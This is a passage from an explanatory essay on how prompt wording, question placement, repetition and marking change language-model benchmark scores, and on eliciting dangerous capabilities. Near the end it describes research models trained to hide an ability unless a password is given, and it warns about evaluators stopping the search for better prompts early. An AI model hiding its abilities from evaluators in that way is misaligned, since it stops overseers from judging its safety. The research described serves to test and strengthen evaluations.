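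Repeating the options at the end recovered more than half of the loss, which is good evidence for the explanation. The result with blocked options is less clear because the score fell well below that of the question-first prompt. Some of that drop probably came from interfering with a trained model, not just from the missing information.

The passages in these tests averaged no more than about 350 words, far shorter than a 90,000-token document. The gap was 6 to 7 points on the two sets with the shortest passages and 21 to 25 points on the other two, so it may well grow with length, but the sets also differ in other ways. In a separate test with five retrieved passages per question, Ok and Lee again found that putting the question last helped, this time by 15 points on F1, a measure of how well the words in an answer match those in the correct one.

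### Asking before and after the document

Putting the question both before and after the text could avoid the drawbacks of either position alone. Liu and colleagues tried this on two tasks and got very different results.

In the first task, the model received up to 300 pairs of long random identifiers and had to return the one paired with a given key. With the key only at the end, the lowest score was 45.6%. With the key at both the start and the end, every model was nearly perfect, and one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 100% on the longest lists. (Claude 1.3 had been nearly perfect anyway.)

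The second task was closer to ordinary use. The model received 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which answered the question. Asking the question both before and after the passages helped slightly when the relevant passage was at the very start and hurt slightly when it was elsewhere. The model still had trouble using passages in the middle. When the question came only at the end, this problem was serious enough that GPT-3.5-Turbo's worst scores with 20 or 30 passages were below the 56.1% it got with none.

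The difference probably arises because nothing marks a random key as important until it appears in the question. When the question comes first, the model only has to find an exact match. A Wikipedia passage has a recognisable subject even without the question, and the other passages were chosen for their relevance to the same question, so putting the question first does less to separate the right passage from the rest.

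Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, also found no benefit from asking the question twice. They tested five models on three sets of reading questions, for 15 comparisons. Asking before and after the text scored higher than asking only after it in three comparisons, lower in eight and the same in four. The difference was never more than three points. Repeating the question three or five times made no significant difference either.

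### Repeating the whole prompt

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent the entire prompt twice in a row. Every token in the second copy can attend to all of the first, so the model can use the question when processing the document and the document when processing the question. They tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February and March 2025.

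When the models were told not to reason first, the repeated prompt did significantly better in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worse in none. The significance threshold was lenient, allowing a one-in-ten chance of a false result in each comparison, but chance alone would have produced only about seven significant results, some of them losses. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated content.

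In the most striking case, Leviathan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite a list of 50 names followed by a request for the 25th. Its score rose from 21.3% to 97.3% when the input contained the prompt twice. That 76-point gain is larger than those from "Let's think step by step" and the Claude 2.1 prefill, but the researchers had designed the task to favor their method. In the original prompt, the model reads all 50 names before it learns that it will need to count them. The second copy lets it reread the list already knowing the question.

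Fifty names are not a long document, and the method looks much less impressive on longer texts. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, tested it on Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, using the *RULER* collection of long-document tasks. They also tried repeating only selected parts of the prompt, mostly the words the model found hardest to predict. Scores are in per cent:

| Length of input | Prompt once | Whole prompt twice | Selected parts repeated |
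|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 77.7 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| 8,000 tokens | 80.0 | 82.3 | 83.8 |
| 16,000 tokens | 72.3 | 72.3 | 73.2 |

The gains from repeating the whole prompt are small enough to be chance with about 1,300 questions, and there was no gain at 16,000 tokens. Full repetition also lowered the same model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 62.5% to 60.3%.

Repeating the whole prompt also doubles the memory the model needs for it and quadruples the work of comparing its tokens with one another. A document that takes up more than half of the context window can't be repeated.

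### Models that reason first

Most of these effects shrink when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. When Leviathan and colleagues asked models to think step by step, repeating the prompt helped in five of 28 comparisons, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the other 22. They point out that written reasoning often starts by restating parts of the prompt, so the model already does some of the repetition itself.

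The order of the document and question matters less when the model reasons before answering. Ok and Lee tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a much stronger model than the 21 open ones, with its thinking mode off. It scored 87.4% with the passage first and 75.5% with the passage last. Asking for a chain of thought cut the gap from about 12 points to 2. The model writes its reasoning after the whole prompt, so it can compare the options with the passage at that point even if it could not do so earlier.

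Reasoning models also quote a great deal without being asked. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured the share of seven models' reasoning that consisted of three-word sequences copied from the prompt. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, the share ranged from 20.0% for a Claude model to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. At 64,000 tokens, it was 29.7% for Claude and 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. Much of the copied text was in long passages. The paper treats the copying as a fault to be trained away, so there is reason to doubt that telling such a model to quote more would help. An instruction to find relevant quotations might still improve the model's choice of what to copy.

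No published test appears to compare question positions, or prompts with and without a quote-first instruction, on the current Claude models. The effects may well be small. According to Anthropic's current guide, thinking is always on in several of these models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, though they may still answer easy questions directly. A tester therefore can't turn thinking off to repeat the experiments in which order and repetition mattered most.

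### Anthropic's figure of 30%

Anthropic has advised users for years to put the question after a long document. An early 2024 version of its guide, *Long context window tips*, says Claude "generally performs noticeably better" in this order but gives no figure. Willison (2024), in *Long context prompting tips*, shows that by August 2024 the guide had put a number on the benefit. It said that answers in Anthropic's tests were "up to 30%" better with this order, particularly when the input was complicated and combined several documents.

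Anthropic's guide still included the 30% figure in October 2025. The November 2026 version keeps the advice and says that the order improves performance across all models, but omits the figure. Anthropic gives no reason for the change.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the design of the tests behind the figure. The guide doesn't give the model, task or number of questions, or link to any results. The early 2024 version links to the September 2023 study, but that study didn't vary the question's position, so it can't be the source of the figure.

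The 30% is hard to interpret without knowing the experiment's design. If a model scores 60% with the question first, an improvement of 30 percentage points would take it to 90%, a relative improvement of 30% to 78%, and 30% fewer errors to 72%. "Up to" also suggests that 30% was the best of several results, and the average could have been much lower. The independent experiments make the advice believable, at least for models that answer without reasoning, but they can't confirm the number.

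The current guide also still advises quoting first, but it leaves out a useful detail from the early 2024 guide, which told users to have Claude write "No relevant quotes" if it found none and say so if the document did not contain the answer. This gave the model an alternative to quoting an irrelevant sentence, which the Claude 2.1 prefill had not provided. The current guide's example asks only for relevant quotations and then for an answer based on them.

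## How can an evaluation allow for prompts nobody has tried?

A model's score with one prompt is a lower bound on what it could score with the best prompt. For text-davinci-002 on MultiArith, the plain prompt set that bound at 17.7%, and "Let's think step by step" raised it to 78.7%. If P is a set of prompts and p is the one the tester used, then:

```
accuracy(model, p)  ≤  highest accuracy(model, q) for any q in P
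```

A high score can show that a model has an ability. A low score alone isn't enough to show that the model lacks it, because the tester would also have to rule out every other prompt in P, including those nobody has written yet.

The set of prompts P can't include every possible text, because a prompt containing the answer key would give most models a perfect score. The argument only makes sense for prompts that someone could write without knowing the answers. It also depends on reliable scoring, since text-davinci-002 once scored 100% on a rhyming test just by repeating each word.

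### One prompt, the average or the best

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that testers should try many prompts and choose a summary to suit the purpose of the test. The main options answer different questions:

| Score reported | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | How well does the model do with these exact words? |
| Average over many prompts | How well will it do for someone who words the request in some ordinary way? |
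| Best prompt found | How well can it do for someone who has looked for a good prompt? |

The average score across prompts suits a developer announcing a new model, because the model's users will all phrase their requests differently. The score with the best prompt suits a company that will put every customer's request inside the same instruction. It also suits a test for dangerous abilities, because one person who finds a prompt that works can share it. A test with a single fixed prompt takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but few readers care how a model scores with that exact wording.

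Whether an evaluation reports a model's best score or its average across prompts can change which model looks best. Mizrahi and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, checked the results by hand, and kept about 200 paraphrases per task. They tested each paraphrase on 100 questions. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest best-prompt score of the 16 models, at 74%, but they averaged only 17% and 15% across the paraphrases.

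In the rhyming prompts that Mizrahi and colleagues print, the model must choose which of two words rhymes with a third, so guessing should score about 50%. Averages this low suggest that most paraphrases led to replies the marking program didn't accept. With text-davinci-002, changing the comma before the two options to a colon raised the score of one of these prompts from 8% to 85%.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, separators and spacing. Across 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 points. The largest gap they report, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. They recommend publishing the range of scores instead of a single number.

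Giving every model the same prompt doesn't necessarily make a comparison fair, because a format that suits one model may not suit another. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. When one led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a different format.

### Why the winning prompt needs fresh questions

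The highest of many scores is partly luck. Suppose k prompts are all equally good, with a true accuracy of p, and the tester tries each on n questions. The best measured score will be roughly:

```
expected best score  ≈  p + c(k) × sqrt( p × (1 - p) / n )
```

Here c(k) is the expected largest value among k random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.8 for 16 draws and 2.8 for 240. If every prompt's true accuracy is 50%, the tester can expect these results:

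| Prompts tried | Best score, 100 questions | Best score, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 59% | 53% |
| 240 | 64% | 54% |

Picking the highest scorer among 240 equally good prompts on 100 questions would therefore appear to gain 14 points, even though the real gain is zero. This calculation assumes that the chance errors in the prompts' scores are independent. Prompts tested on the same questions usually share some of that error, so the real inflation tends to be smaller.

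An evaluation can choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. The second set plays no part in the choice, so the selection doesn't inflate the reported score. Mizrahi and colleagues advise application developers to do this. Luck can't explain their rhyming result, though. If all 240 paraphrases had a true accuracy of 17%, the best would be expected to score about 28%, far below the observed 74%.

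### How much of the variation comes from marking?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) think researchers have exaggerated how sensitive models are to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and compared marking by fixed rules with marking by a second language model, which judged whether each reply matched the correct answer.

On one set of science questions, the fixed rule compared the probabilities of the answer options, and Gemma-2's score ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. With the judge, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. (The paper says that a range of 0.17 remained, but that is impossible with such a small standard deviation, so it probably means 0.017.)

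Careful rules can mark answers as well as a judge can. On MATH, where the rules recognised different ways of writing the same expression, the ranking of the models was about equally stable with either method. A tester who finds a large difference between prompts should therefore check the marking first.

Better marking doesn't remove all the variation. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of replies, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 52% did. Average scores can stay stable while the answers to individual questions change, because the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

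When a model judges the answers, the rankings can also depend on the wording of the judge's prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested five paraphrases of the instructions given to a model that judged factual answers. GPT-4o came first under some of them and third under another, while a Qwen model ranged from first to fourth. On a test of conversation, all five paraphrases produced the same ranking.

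Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, tested more than 20 models on several wordings of each question, using other models to check that the meaning was the same. On MMLU, the typical model answered 37% of questions correctly under some wordings but not others. The figure was 20% to 24% on two mathematics tests and a software tool-use test.

This matters even when two models have the same average. Let A be the share of a question's wordings that a model answers correctly. For k randomly chosen wordings:

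```
chance of at least one success  =  average over questions of  1 - (1 - A)^k
chance that all k succeed       =  average over questions of  A^k
```

A model that answers half the questions correctly under every wording and the rest under none averages 50%. So does a model that answers every question correctly under half of its wordings. With five randomly chosen wordings per question, the first model succeeds at least once on 50% of questions and all five times on the same 50%. The second succeeds at least once on 97% of questions and all five times on 3%.

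Real models differ less, but the difference can still affect which one to choose. On MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had almost identical averages, but LLaMA-3 was 10.0 points more likely to succeed on all five wordings, while LLaMA-3.1 was 9.3 points more likely to succeed on at least one. LLaMA-3.1 would be the better choice for someone who can check answers and retry, and LLaMA-3 for someone who can't.

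"At least one success" is a generous measure on multiple-choice tests. A model that guessed at random among four options, independently for each of five wordings, would answer a question correctly at least once 76% of the time. The measure also lets the successful wording differ from question to question, and someone who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which wording produced it.

Faghih and colleagues got some of this information with the same amount of computation as an ordinary run, by testing two wordings on half the questions. This method estimated the average about as precisely as a normal accuracy score on all but the smallest of their six benchmarks.

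### Single sentences in 2026

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and added a length limit to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool. The prompt told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls, such as running a program, and at most 100 in its final response unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing before the release had shown no loss.

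While investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the length limit on 20 April.

A drop that small is easy to miss. If it means three percentage points on a test where the model scores about 80%, a tester would need roughly 1,400 questions per prompt for the difference to reach two standard errors. Comparing the two prompts question by question could reduce that number. The drop was also only one of several results, and some scores will fall by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when both models' scores drop.

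The complaints are weak evidence about the length limit, because they had begun in early March and Anthropic traced them partly to a lower default reasoning effort and a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. But Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so the limit may still have had the opposite effect to "Let's think step by step".

Anthropic has since cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports no measurable loss on Anthropic's coding evaluations. This is encouraging, but the first tests of the length limit had also found no loss.

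A sentence about ownership had a much larger effect. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's November guide to prompting Claude Fable 5.2, which suggests telling the model "You are the owner and long-term maintainer of this codebase" and adding that the design is up to it. In small coding tasks, the model merged duplicated code into one shared function in under 10% of runs without the sentence and in about 75% with it.

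This measures behaviour rather than ability, since the model could merge duplicated code all along and sometimes did. Leaving such code alone is often sensible in someone else's project, where an unrequested change might be unwelcome. But a benchmark that counted duplicated code as a mistake would show the difference as a gain of at least 65 points, and a reader who saw only the scores could easily mistake it for a gain in programming skill.

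### Looking for abilities that a test has missed

Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2024 model card for Claude 3 that its testing might have under-elicited the model. Under-elicitation is a serious problem when a developer uses a low score as evidence that a model is safe.

METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines for finding such failures. The tester starts with a set of development tasks and gives the model suitable tools and room to write out its reasoning. The tester then reads the failed attempts, fixes what can be fixed, and moves on to a separate set of test tasks. How to handle a failure depends on its cause:

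| Cause of failure | Example | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A refusal, a formatting mistake or a bug that cuts off the instructions | Fixes it, even during the final test, or counts the attempt as a success |
| Real | Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on the development tasks, then accepts any failures on the final test |
| Tradeoff | Checking each step so carefully that the model runs out of tokens | Fixes it on the development tasks, or treats it as spurious |

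Reading replies this way could well have revealed Claude 2.1's problem in 2023, because many of its failed replies looked like refusals. But a tester might have misclassified them, because they could also fit a category that METR lists as a real failure, trouble using information from earlier in the context.

The arithmetic failures of 2022 would have been harder to recognise. When text-davinci-002 answered "3 days" to the problem about Megan's sweets, it gave a wrong answer in the right format, so it just looked bad at arithmetic. METR's procedure would catch this case because it requires chain-of-thought reasoning from the start, but that technique was already well known by 2024. A model that needed an equally useful but undiscovered technique would give the same kind of ordinary wrong answer.

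METR calls its recommendations informed guesses and says it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. The UK AI Security Institute's more recent *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* similarly tells researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test questions out of the development data, and report techniques that didn't work. It also tells them to fix glaring failures and try all the prompting techniques that might help. The institute describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", which seems fair given how hard it has been to guess good phrases.

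Reading failed attempts takes a lot of work when each one is a long record of an agent's actions. The UK AI Security Institute produces thousands of these transcripts, and its *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) gives early results from analysing them.

The European Union's code of practice for AI requires its signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The methods, such as prompt engineering, extra computing time and further training, must match what a potential misuser could do. This standard rises as methods improve, but it can't require a method that nobody has discovered.

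Removing lines one at a time, as Anthropic did, is a useful way to check an existing prompt and takes one extra run per line. But it can miss the effects of combinations, and Anthropic says the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. A prompt with 100 lines has 4,950 pairs of lines, too many to test routinely. Removing lines also can't show how much a new sentence would help. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release riskier changes gradually.

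Another approach is to test the elicitation methods. *The Elicitation Game* describes models that researchers trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers know the ability is there, so they can measure how well a method recovers it without the password. METR suggests a similar check for a whole evaluation. A method that recovers a deliberately hidden ability might still miss one that is hard to reach for some other reason.

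### How much searching is enough?

Searching for prompts gets expensive quickly. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated that running their full set of tests on GPT-4 would cost thousands of dollars. For OpenAI's models, they searched for the best prompt in three rounds, trying every paraphrase on ten questions, the best 100 on another ten, and the best ten on the rest. With 175 paraphrases and 100 questions, this takes 3,550 requests instead of 17,500.

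Sclar and colleagues used a method that gives more questions to the formats that look most promising so far. They searched 320 formats per task on GPT-3.5 for less than $10 on average. The method keeps costs down by dropping formats early, so it can drop a good one that does badly on a few questions by chance.

Tests of agents cost far more per attempt. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds, which are the programs and instructions that organise a model's work on a task. Each scaffold was to be tested with five models on 139 tasks that involve research, files and several steps of reasoning. With three attempts at each task, the design called for 6,255 runs. Testing 240 prompts in the same way would take about 500,000 runs.

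The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder tasks by up to 28 points when Starace excluded attempts affected by a software defect, and by 14 points when those attempts counted as wrong. One scaffold also had different tools, so instructions alone may not explain the gap. Among the Claude models, the strongest had the largest gap once the affected attempts were excluded, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points. These results give no sign that the problem will reliably disappear as models improve.

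Unequal tuning can also distort comparisons. Starace notes that in one study, METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others. The researchers treated their results as reasonable lower bounds. Giving each model the same amount of tuning would make scores easier to compare, though the same hours might still help one model more than another.

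A random search can at least put a number on what remains. Suppose a tester draws 100 prompts at random from a large collection and none of them passes some limit. If 3% of the collection could pass it, the chance of missing them all would be:

```
(1 - 0.03)^100  ≈  0.048
```

The tester can therefore be about 95% confident that no more than roughly 3% of the prompts in that collection would pass. But 3% of a large collection is still a lot of prompts, and a user needs to find only one of them. The result also doesn't apply to prompts outside the collection. For example, a collection made by rewording "The answer (arabic numerals) is" would probably not have included "Let's think step by step".

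METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. It accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that works. An honest tester of GPT-3 in 2020 could well have made that declaration. As a check, METR proposes having another team try to beat the result later, which is roughly what Kojima and colleagues did for arithmetic.

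A developer advertising a model benefits from a high score, so the risk is a prompt tuned too closely to the test. METR treats a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks as a warning sign of such tuning. But when a high score would mean that a model is dangerous, the developer benefits from stopping the search for better prompts early. METR therefore also warns against lowering the score by choosing which attempts to exclude or rerun.

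A safety margin allows for improvements that the search didn't find. The evaluator adds an estimate of the possible gain before comparing the result with a danger threshold:

```
measured score + allowance for better elicitation  <  danger threshold
```

The size of the allowance is hard to choose. Starace cites a study in which better elicitation raised a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model's score on a programming benchmark from 33% to 62.2%, a gain of about 29 points. The prompt additions raised text-davinci-002's score by 61 points and Claude 2.1's by 71. An allowance of 10 points would have been far too small in all three cases, but one of 70 would put almost any model over almost any threshold.

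A developer could instead base its margin on training compute, as a measure of overall progress. The UK AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The developer could then plan its precautions as if its model had been trained with 20 times as much compute. That would be a demanding standard, but the estimate still comes from techniques that people have already tried.
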